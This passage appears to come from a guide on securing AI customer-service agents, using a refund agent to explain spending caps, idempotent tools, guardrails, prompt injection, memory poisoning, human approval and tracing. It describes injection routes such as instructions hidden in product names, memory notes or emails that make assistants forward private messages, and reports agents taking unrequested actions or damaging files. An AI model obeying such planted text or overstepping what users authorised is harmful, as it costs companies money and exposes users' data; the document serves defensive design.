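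Such totals will sometimes block honest customers. After a product recall, valid requests could use up the daily total by noon, so somebody has to be available to raise it. Staff also need a quick way to stop the agent if it is paying refunds it shouldn't. Kartakis and colleagues recommend a switch that turns off a single tool. With one, staff could stop refunds at once while the agent continued to answer questions.

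### Tools that are safe to retry

Calls to other systems sometimes fail briefly. Kartakis and colleagues recommend retrying them automatically after increasingly long pauses, such as one, two and four seconds, to give the other system time to recover. Retrying a search is harmless, but retrying a payment pays the customer twice if the first call succeeded and only the confirmation was lost.

Kartakis and colleagues therefore advise developers to make tools "idempotent", which means that repeating a call has the same effect as making it once. For refunds, it can work like this:

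1. Code builds an ID from the order number and the returned item, such as "order 1042, item 1".
2. The payment system records the ID before it pays, and blocks any other request with the same ID.
3. After paying, it stores the result with the ID.
4. If the same ID arrives again, it returns the stored result and pays nothing.

The choice of ID matters because an agent can repeat a payment in two ways. The software may resend a request after a timeout, or the model may respond to the timeout by calling the refund function again. A random ID created for each call by the model catches only the resent request, while an ID based on the order and item catches both. It also prevents a second payment if the customer asks again the next day, but still allows a refund for another item in the same order. Adding the amount to the ID would weaken this protection, since the model might request $90 the first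 time and $89.99 the second.

The payment system could also crash after recording the ID but before paying. It would then block every further attempt, and the customer would never receive the money. To avoid this, a separate program can look for refunds left unfinished for too long and check with the bank or card company whether they were paid.

The tool also has to report uncertain results accurately. Google Cloud advises developers to have each tool return a status, such as success or error, but a timeout doesn't show which of these occurred. If the refund function reports a timeout as an error, the agent may tell the customer that the refund failed when the money is already on its way. With a third status, "unknown", the agent could look up the refund by its ID before replying or trying again.

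## Guardrails on inputs, outputs and tool calls

Permissions and spending caps limit what the refund agent can do, but they don't check whether a refund is deserved. Someone could still trick the agent into making a $90 payment that is within every limit. Guardrails check the content of messages, tool calls and replies, and can block them. OpenAI recommends combining several specialised guardrails, because one alone is unlikely to give enough protection. It also says guardrails need strict access controls alongside them.

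### What each layer can stop

Apart from tool risk ratings, OpenAI's guide lists six types:

| Guardrail | What it checks | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance classifier | The customer's message | Off-topic questions, such as the height of the Empire State Building | A false refund claim, which is on topic |
| Safety classifier | The customer's message | Attempts to override the agent's instructions or extract them | Instructions that reach the agent through a document |
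| Moderation | The customer's message | Hate speech and harassment | Polite fraud |
| Rules | The customer's message | Overlong messages, banned terms and known patterns | The same request in different words |
| Personal-data filter | The agent's reply | A card number in the reply | Personal details in an unusual format |
| Output validation | The agent's reply | Wording that would embarrass the company | A payment the agent has already made |

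The classifiers and the moderation service use models, so they can recognise a request in unfamiliar wording, but they make mistakes that are hard to predict. Rules give the same result every time and take almost no computing power, but they catch only what a developer anticipated.

A personal-data filter can detect an address without identifying whose it is. The refund agent may repeat a customer's own address but must not reveal anyone else's, so the filter needs the logged-in customer's record to compare addresses against. Without that record, the developer has to block all addresses or allow them all.

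In OpenAI's diagram, the input checks produce a single combined result, safe or unsafe. A customer whose message fails is told to try again, but not what to change. The developer should at least log which check failed, since swearing and attempted fraud call for different responses.

Kartakis and colleagues divide Google's approach into three layers. The first is the agent's "constitution", their term for the policies in its system instructions. These policies influence everything the agent does, but the main model has to apply them itself, so a message that misleads the model can also cause it to break them. Some developers train models to rank a company's instructions above text from users and third parties, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI laboratories. This training strengthens the first layer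 but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the policies.

The second layer enforces the policies with input classifiers, output filters and a pause for human review of risky actions. To classify inputs, Kartakis and colleagues suggest services such as Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. That score can help catch abusive messages, but not a polite request for an undeserved refund.

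The third layer is continuous testing, which can show where the other two layers fail but doesn't block anything itself. Teams rerun their full set of tests after any change to the model or its safety systems, and testers try to break the agent. After an incident, the team adds the attack to its permanent tests and updates the filter or instructions. Kartakis and colleagues say this blocks the exploit "for good". That is optimistic, because a filter that stops one attack may miss a variation of it.

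Google Cloud's guide recommends running automated security tests on every code change. Teams should also run these tests on a schedule, because new attacks can appear even when the code hasn't changed. The guide describes checks on prompts and final outputs but not on tool results, which can also contain harmful instructions.

### Parallel and blocking checks

A guardrail can detect an attack too late to stop it. OpenAI's guide says its development kit uses "optimistic execution" by default, so the agent starts work while the guardrails are still running. If a guardrail finds a breach, it raises an exception that stops the run.

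OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the kit's JavaScript version, confirms that checks run in parallel with the agent by default and warns that the agent may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers. Stopping the run does not undo what those tools did. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes an input check blocking, so the agent starts only after the check passes.

Suppose the check takes 1.2 seconds and each model call takes 0.8 seconds. A customer's message tricks the agent into skipping both lookups and requesting a refund at once:

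| Time | Parallel check (default) | Blocking check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The check and the agent both start. | Only the check starts. |
| 0.8 seconds | The agent calls the refund function, which pays. | The check is still running. |
| 1.2 seconds | The check fails and stops the run. | The check fails, and the agent never starts. |
| Result | The customer has the money and an error message. | The company has paid nothing. |

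The agent's log may now show a blocked attack while the payment system shows a refund. Ordinary tests could easily miss this problem. In a normal run, the agent makes two lookups first and requests the payment after at least 2.4 seconds, so the check finishes in time.

OpenAI's diagram shows the refund call only after the message has passed the checks, which is the blocking order. But the sample code in the same guide keeps the default, so a developer who copies it gets parallel checks. OpenAI's newer *Guardrails and human review* uses a blocking check in its example and recommends blocking when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more.

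Blocking adds 1.2 seconds to every request in this example, including questions about shoe sizes. A developer can avoid most of that delay by checking messages in parallel and attaching a separate guardrail to the refund tool, so that customers wait for the extra check only when the agent tries to issue a refund. In OpenAI's kit, tool guardrails run before and after each call. They can let the call through, skip it and send the model an explanation, or stop the run.

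Developers also need to know which parts of the system a guardrail covers. In OpenAI's kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final reply. If a general agent receives the message and hands it to a refund agent, the refund agent's input guardrails don't run.

Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer has defined, but OpenAI says they do not cover handoffs between agents, tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for operating a computer and running commands. An agent that clicks "Refund" on a screen would therefore bypass a guardrail on the refund function. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that performs the action. For refunds, the safest place is the payment system, because every refund has to pass through it.

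A check can also fail to run. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking an action if its review times out or is unavailable. The same rule makes sense for refunds, though a company may prefer to let questions about shoes through unchecked.

Guardrail code needs testing like any other code. One example in OpenAI's documentation appears to have its condition reversed, so that a guardrail against maths homework triggers when a message is *not* homework. Testing it with one message it should block and one it should allow would reveal the mistake.

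### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest messages would raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
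| Honest messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if a share *b* of messages are attacks, and the filter catches a share *c* of attacks and flags a share *f* of honest messages, then:

share of alarms that are real = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Catching every attack would barely improve this figure, because it would add only five real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the figure to 49%. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, 91% of the filter's alarms would be real if one message in ten were an attack. Results from a vendor's test set with equal numbers of attacks and honest messages can therefore be misleading about how a filter will perform in production.

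The 1% false-alarm rate in this example is realistic. On a set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Among 99,900 honest messages, these rates would produce about 100, 600 and 2,200 false alarms.

Adding guardrails makes false alarms more common if any one of them can block a message. OpenAI's diagram has four input checks. If each wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages, independently of the others, together they would block 3.9% of honest messages.

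An agent that also checks tool results has more chances to stop a harmless request. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this by replaying the tool calls of 97 harmless tasks. One widely used filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the tool results, which would have stopped 69% of the tasks, although it had flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails. Another filter flagged a message confirming a password change. A third, trained on the kinds of text that agents read, flagged nothing. Liu therefore advises teams to test filters on their own agent's tool results.

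The response to an alarm also matters. If the company rejects every flagged message, it turns away 999 honest customers. If staff instead spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, they need about 36 hours. A less disruptive response is to let the agent continue without its refund tool. The agent can still answer honest customers, although their refunds have to wait for a person, and it can't give money to dishonest ones.

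### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. The Frontier Model Forum says the problem arises because trusted instructions and untrusted data are not clearly separated. A model receives the company's rules, the customer's message and the tool results together as text, and nothing in that format ensures that it obeys only the rules.

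The user supplies the harmful text in a direct injection, but in an indirect one someone else puts it in a source that the agent later reads, so the user may have done nothing wrong. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from a stranger with hidden instructions that make an assistant forward its user's private messages.

For the refund agent, harmful text could arrive in four ways:

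| Route | Possible source | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | A customer | Input guardrail |
| Retrieved document | A product review in the search index | Check on search results |
| Tool result | A product name written by an outside seller | Guardrail after the tool call |
| Stored memory | A note from an earlier conversation | Check when the agent saves or reads a memory |

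A filter on the user's message covers only the first route. An honest customer might ask "Can I return these shoes?" and pass every input check, but the agent then looks up the shoes and reads an instruction that a seller has put in the product name. An output filter may not help either, since the agent can make a payment and still write a normal reply.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider the risk of injection low when a customer service agent searches only internal documents, partly because the company could probably find out which employee had planted an instruction. Customer reviews don't offer that protection, so a developer should keep them out of the index that holds the refund policy.

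Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* explains that memory poisoning works because text planted in an agent's memory becomes a privileged input that the agent reads back in later sessions. A harmful note saved on Monday can therefore affect a harmless request on Friday. Restoring an earlier version of the agent's code would not remove the note.

Agent Memory Guard is a free tool that screens everything an agent writes to its memory or reads from it. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of security risks. Developers can also record the source and date of every memory. If a source later proves harmful, staff can find and delete everything the agent saved from it.

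OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents, with more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, presents "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do, as the first risk and memory poisoning as the sixth in *Agentic Security*. He notes that companies increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of further training, so harmful data that once had to enter a controlled training process can reach an agent in use. He advises developers to validate information before storing it and to keep memories isolated.

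OWASP also has a list of risks for language-model applications in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, security practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the August 2026 edition, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injections, so fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that practitioners overestimate the threat. The potential damage is a better reason for caution than the ranking, especially for agents that can pay out money.

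### Defences by design

In one test of agents, Liu found that filters set to allow 1% false alarms caught between 0.5% and 82% of injected tool results. Even at 82%, too many attacks get through for an agent that handles payments. In December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

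OpenAI's guide for building agents described filters at length, but its later *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filtering inputs is not enough and that developers should limit what a successful attack can do. It compares an agent to an employee who can give refunds. Customers will sometimes mislead the employee, so the company caps refunds and flags suspicious messages.

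OpenAI looks for combinations of a "source", which gives an attacker a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the refund agent, the customer's message is a source and the payment function is a sink. One ChatGPT safeguard detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

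Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Their paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. | It picks the wrong action. |
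| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data. | Outside data changes the content of a call, such as the text of an email. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | A harmful document gets the wrong answer for itself. |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text but has no tools. | The second model returns false information. |
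| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside data. | Outside data changes the values that the program uses. |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply. | The message has already influenced the choice of action. |

The dual-model design shows how a model can use information without reading it. Suppose an assistant has to send a file to an address somewhere in a long email:

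1. The planning model asks the second model to find the address.
2. The second model reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software stores the address under a label, such as `ADDRESS_1`.
4. The planning model calls the email tool with that label.
5. The software replaces the label with the actual address and sends the file.

The planning model never reads the email, so instructions in the email cannot change its plan. But they can still make the second model return an attacker's address, so the software needs a rule about who may receive the file.

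CaMeL, a version of the code-then-execute design, can enforce such rules. The Frontier Model Forum explains that CaMeL turns a user's request into a program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It could, for example, refuse to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but someone still has to write the right rules.

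Another approach is to never give an agent all three parts of what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can pass private data to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum suggests, for example, letting an email agent read only messages from trusted senders, or write only to approved recipients. However, this rule addresses only data theft. An agent that can read customers' messages and make payments could still pay a dishonest customer, even without access to private data.

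These designs make agents less useful, by an amount that depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss ten applications but assess the loss by argument rather than measurement. They expect an email assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because a stranger's email should rarely decide which actions it takes. An agent that queries databases loses more, because a model that can't read the results can't check whether they answer the question and try again if they don't. For file searches, a fixed list of commands removes most of the benefit of using a language model. Several of these designs also limit an agent's ability to change course after each result.

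For a customer service agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a list of approved requests. Software compares each message with the list by cosine similarity and carries out the closest request if the two are similar enough. Every request on the list is safe to carry out, but the agent will refuse honest customers whose requests the developers did not foresee.

The refund agent could combine several of these ideas:

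1. A model without tools reads the customer's message and returns only an item number and one of four reasons: "changed mind", "late parcel", "damaged" or "other".
2. Ordinary code checks that the item belongs to the logged-in customer, and fetches the purchase and delivery dates.
3. The code applies the refund policy and pays if the rules allow it. It sends damage claims and all requests marked "other" to a person.
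4. Another model writes the reply from the result alone, without seeing the customer's message.

A message can now affect only the choice of item and reason. Customers can still lie about damaged shoes, as they always could to human staff, but a person now reviews those claims. The main drawback is that the "other" category includes the unusual requests that were the best argument for using an agent, so the company would save less work than it had hoped.

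The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining fixed controls with classifiers, since fixed controls alone may restrict an agent too much. In this design, a classifier could flag customers who report damage unusually often. It would sometimes be wrong, but a missed case would cost the company at most the price of the shoes, and a false alarm would only lead a person to check the claim more closely.

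## Human approval and handover

A company that sends damage claims and unusual refunds to a person has to decide which cases that person sees, what information comes with them and how much time each one gets. In human approval, the agent pauses until a person accepts the proposed action. In a handover, the person takes over the task. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers a version of each, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A user can confirm a proposed action, or the agent can return control to an operator, who changes the details or adds information before the action happens.

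### When a person steps in

OpenAI advises that a human step in when an agent fails repeatedly or an action is high-risk. For repeated failure, it leaves the limit on retries or actions to the developer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when a second model reviews its actions. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

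OpenAI's examples of high-risk actions are cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments. A tool's risk rating can also trigger the pause. The guides differ on whether the refund agent should ask before it pays $90 for a pair of shoes:

| Guide | Advice or example | Approval for a $90 refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | The agent checks the policy and the date, then pays. | None shown |
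| OpenAI | A person oversees large refunds and payments. | Unclear, since the refund is small but is also a payment |
| Kartakis and colleagues | The system "must pause" for high-risk or ambiguous actions. | Depends on how the company rates the refund |
| IMDA | Checkpoints can cover irreversible actions, including payments. | Likely, unless the company sets a minimum amount |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No high-impact action goes ahead without prior approval. | Depends on how the company rates the refund |

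The first and third rows both come from Google. A developer who copies the startup guide's example gets an agent that pays without human approval, while *Prototype to Production* requires a pause if the company considers refunds high-risk. The startup guide does mention human oversight, but as a feature of Google's coding assistant.

Singapore's framework, published by IMDA, has the most detailed list of checkpoints. IMDA suggests requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. In IMDA's case study of the recruitment company X0PA, agents score and rank job applicants, but people decide on the shortlist and the final selection.

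The six agencies want checkpoints wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as before system resets or the deletion of critical records. They advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement could be less reliable than it appears.

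The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. That complicates the rule about ambiguous actions, because the agent's model often has to recognise the ambiguity. Code can catch some cases, such as a lookup that returns two orders, and the agent's own questions help with others. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, so fixed checkpoints are still needed alongside these questions.

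### How a run pauses and resumes

OpenAI's guide says an agent can stop and hand back control, but doesn't explain how to save a run and continue it later. For the refund agent, it could work like this:

1. The model proposes a call to the refund function for order 1042, item 1.
2. Ordinary code compares the call with the approval rules and holds it.
3. The software saves the conversation, the tool results and the exact call in a database, then stops the run. The customer gets a message that a person will review the request.
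4. A reviewer sees the proposed refund with the reasons for it, and approves, rejects or changes it.
5. The software loads the saved run and checks that the facts still hold. If the reviewer approved, it makes the saved call and gives the result to the model. If the reviewer refused, the model receives the refusal and the reason, and writes to the customer.

Google Cloud recommends a database for this kind of saved state, though its example is a new user who leaves a sign-up process and returns later.

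The approval has to apply to the exact call that the reviewer saw. If the software instead tells the model "approved, continue", the model may generate a new call with a different amount. The check in step 5 matters because the wait may last hours, and a colleague could refund the same shoes by telephone in the meantime. The software should measure the 30-day limit to the day the customer asked, so that a slow review doesn't make the customer ineligible for the refund.

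If no reviewer is available, IMDA advises denying the action by default. For a refund, the software can leave the request pending instead of telling the customer the company has refused it.

IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk clearly, instead of showing long logs. A reviewer can approve or reject a simple action, but may do better to edit a complex plan. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for approval or rejection. A good request from the refund agent would show the item, the amount, the purchase and delivery dates, the relevant policy sentence and the customer's photo. The evidence should come directly from the company's records, because the agent's summary could repeat its mistake.

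Many approval requests fall short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 of those the request was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects.

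### The reviewer's load

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day, and 8% of them exceed a $200 approval threshold. At 3 minutes each, the 80 reviews take 4 hours:

hours of review = runs × share needing approval × minutes per case / 60

Lowering the threshold sends more cases to the reviewer. The company can either pay for more hours or give each case less attention:

| Refunds that need approval | Cases per day | Hours at 3 minutes each | Time per case with only 4 hours |
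|---|---|---|---|
| Over $200 | 80 | 4 | 3 minutes |
| Over $100 | 200 | 10 | 72 seconds |
| Over $50 | 500 | 25 | 29 seconds |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 14 seconds |

More review can therefore catch fewer mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 refunds are wrong, including 8 of the 80 largest. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each large refund and catches 75% of the mistakes stops 6 wrong payments. If the same reviewer has to check all 1,000 in 14 seconds each and catches only 20%, they stop 4, probably including only one or two large ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, for coding agents, a system that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the reviewer gets tired.

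People who see too many approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem practitioners call approval fatigue. An attacker could cause it deliberately, for example by sending dozens of ordinary claims before a false one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks.

Automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer. MDDI defines it as placing too much trust in an automated system that has worked well so far. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A company could reduce anchoring by showing reviewers the agent's recommendation only after they have seen the evidence and made their own decision, but this takes longer.

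### Evidence from agents in use

Human involvement appears to be common. For its study of autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic couldn't see its customers' full systems, so it may have missed some approvals. The classification also doesn't measure how carefully the people involved checked anything.

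In Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

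When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always agree. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's engineering post and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates alone don't prove that people are careless. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code proposed. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoided the requests altogether by starting in a mode that skips permission checks.

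### Experiments on approval

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study to find out whether people notice danger. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected 6 that it had allowed.

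Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A refund reviewer with 80 cases a day would reach 50 requests before the end of the shift. However, the testers were approving commands in the middle of other work, whereas a refund reviewer has no other task. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them. Anthropic was testing its own product against the method it wanted to replace, so its result needs independent confirmation, but the gap is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

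People did better in an experiment on everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions.

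Participants in one group approved every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules set in advance |
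|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so the weak point was the people rather than the model. In the group with rules, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

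Yan's comparison is not fully randomised, because later recruits all joined the group with rules. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% accepted a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Still, these participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, written in plain language about familiar things like money and privacy. A refund request can have the same advantages.

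### Reducing the load

The approval threshold should reflect risk by combining the amount with the strength of the evidence. A $250 refund for shoes that the courier has confirmed as returned may be safer than a $60 claim with a blurred photo from a new account. Customers may also learn that claims below $200 go through, so the company should send a random sample of those to a reviewer.

Batch review groups similar cases. If a storm delays 40 parcels, a reviewer can check the courier's report once and then look for refunds that don't fit it. This saves time and makes odd cases easier to spot, but one careless approval can let through 40 mistaken refunds. People may also pay more attention to one larger decision than to many small ones. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, but this is weak evidence for batching refunds because people also reject plans when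 they prefer another approach.

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they still make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. The company says automated review is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It also reports that, among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap.

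A company whose agent issues refunds can't copy this design unchanged. Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and checks whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. This works when the user is a programmer who owns the files, but a dishonest customer will authorise a $1,000 refund they aren't owed. An automated reviewer for refunds has to compare the payment with the policy and the order record instead, and treat the customer's message as a claim to check.

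Review after the fact suits actions that people can undo. Claude Code's automated mode allows edits inside a project without review because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. Refunds are hard to reverse once the money has left, but the company can delay payment. If it sends the day's approved refunds to the bank at 6 p.m., staff can check a sample in the afternoon and cancel the bad ones. This makes every customer wait a few hours longer.

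### When to relax approval

OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but doesn't specify what should produce that confidence. By MDDI's definition, a good record also causes automation bias, so a manager's growing trust is a poor guide to when oversight can be reduced. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater ability. For approvals, that means deciding beforehand what evidence would justify changing when they are required.

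How many refunds a company needs to review depends on the error rate it wants to rule out. If a share *p* of refunds are wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 cases without a mistake are good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 that it is below about 0.1%. At 80 reviews a day, the company would need 4 days to review 300 cases and 38 days to review 3,000.

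Human approval only works if reviewers notice mistakes. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take to decide, since a low rejection rate or very fast decisions may signal rubber-stamping. But a reliable agent would also produce a low rejection rate. To tell which is happening, a company can plant false cases in the queue, such as a refund on the wrong order, and make sure the software never pays them. If reviewers reject 6 of 3,000 real refunds and catch half of the planted mistakes, the agent has probably made about 12 mistakes, an error rate of 0.4%. This estimate assumes the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones.

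The company can then compare the cost of review with the losses it prevents. If the 80 large refunds average $300 and 0.4% are wrong, the company would lose about $96 a day without review. Reviewers who catch half of the mistakes would save $48, but 4 hours of their time at $30 an hour would cost $120. On these figures, having people review every large refund isn't worth the money. It would be worth the money for an action that could cost the company $100,000 or harm someone.

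The evidence applies only to the conditions in which the company collected it. A record on small refunds is weak evidence about large ones, and a new model or a changed policy can bring new mistakes. Dishonest customers may also change their behaviour once they discover that nobody checks. The six agencies therefore recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it again after failures. The company could raise the threshold from $200 to $300, keep reviewing a random sample of the refunds that no longer need approval, and restore the old threshold if the error rate in that sample exceeds a preset limit.

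## Recording and monitoring what the agent does

A company that relaxes human approval needs to know how often the agent pays a wrong refund, which it can learn only from records of past runs. Observability means being able to work out from recorded data what a system did and where it went wrong. Google's fullest guide to observability is *Agent Quality* (2025), from the same Kaggle course as *Prototype to Production*.

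### Logs, traces and metrics

A log lists events with their times, such as "10:01:33, called the order lookup". A trace links the events of one run, so a developer can follow it from the customer's request to the reply. A metric is a number calculated over many runs, such as the average cost of a refund request.

*Agent Quality* recommends logging each model call's input and output, any reasoning the model writes, every tool call with its result or error, and changes to stored information. It also advises developers to log the agent's intended action before it acts and the outcome afterwards. An entry that reads "about to pay order 1042", with no outcome after it, shows that the run stopped during a payment. If the software logged only outcomes, that run would look the same as one in which the agent decided not to pay.

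A shared identifier turns separate events into a trace:

1. When a request arrives, software gives the run a trace ID, usually a long random number.
2. Each operation, such as a model call, creates a record called a span. It contains the trace ID, its own ID, the ID of its parent (the operation that contains it), and its start and end times.
3. When the agent calls another service, its software sends the trace ID and the current span's ID with the request. The service can then add its own spans to the same trace.
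4. Every service sends its spans to a central store, which groups them by trace ID and arranges them by parent.

Tracing is older than AI agents. A history on the AI Engineer website dates it to X-Trace in 2007 and Google's 2010 report on its tracing system, Dapper. A common standard for passing trace IDs between web services followed in 2021.

A trace stops at any service that doesn't keep the trace ID. If an old payment system discards it, the developer can see the call to the refund function but not what the payment system did next. Storing the refund's own ID, "order 1042, item 1", in both the trace and the payment system still lets staff match the records.

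### The refund run as a trace

With the token counts and 0.8-second model calls from earlier examples, the refund run could produce this trace:

| Step | Parent | Input | Output | Duration | Tokens in / out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent run | None | Customer's request | Reply to the customer | 4.0 s | 11,000 / 280 | OK |
| 2. Model call | 1 | Instructions and request | Request to search for "refund policy" | 0.8 s | 2,000 / 80 | OK |
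| 3. Policy search | 1 | "refund policy" | Full refunds within 30 days | 0.2 s | – | OK |
| 4. Model call | 1 | Record so far | Request to fetch the order | 0.8 s | 2,500 / 60 | OK |
| 5. Order lookup | 1 | Customer's ID | Purchase date: 20 July 2025 | 0.1 s | – | OK |
| 6. Model call | 1 | Record so far | Request to refund $90 | 0.8 s | 3,000 / 90 | OK |
| 7. Refund function | 1 | Order 1042, $90 | Success | 0.5 s | – | OK |
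| 8. Model call | 1 | Record so far | "Your refund has gone through" | 0.8 s | 3,500 / 50 | OK |

The model calls take 3.2 of the 4 seconds, so a faster order database would save little time. If the search had returned the outdated 60-day rule, the status would still be "OK", but a developer could find the rule in the output of step 3.

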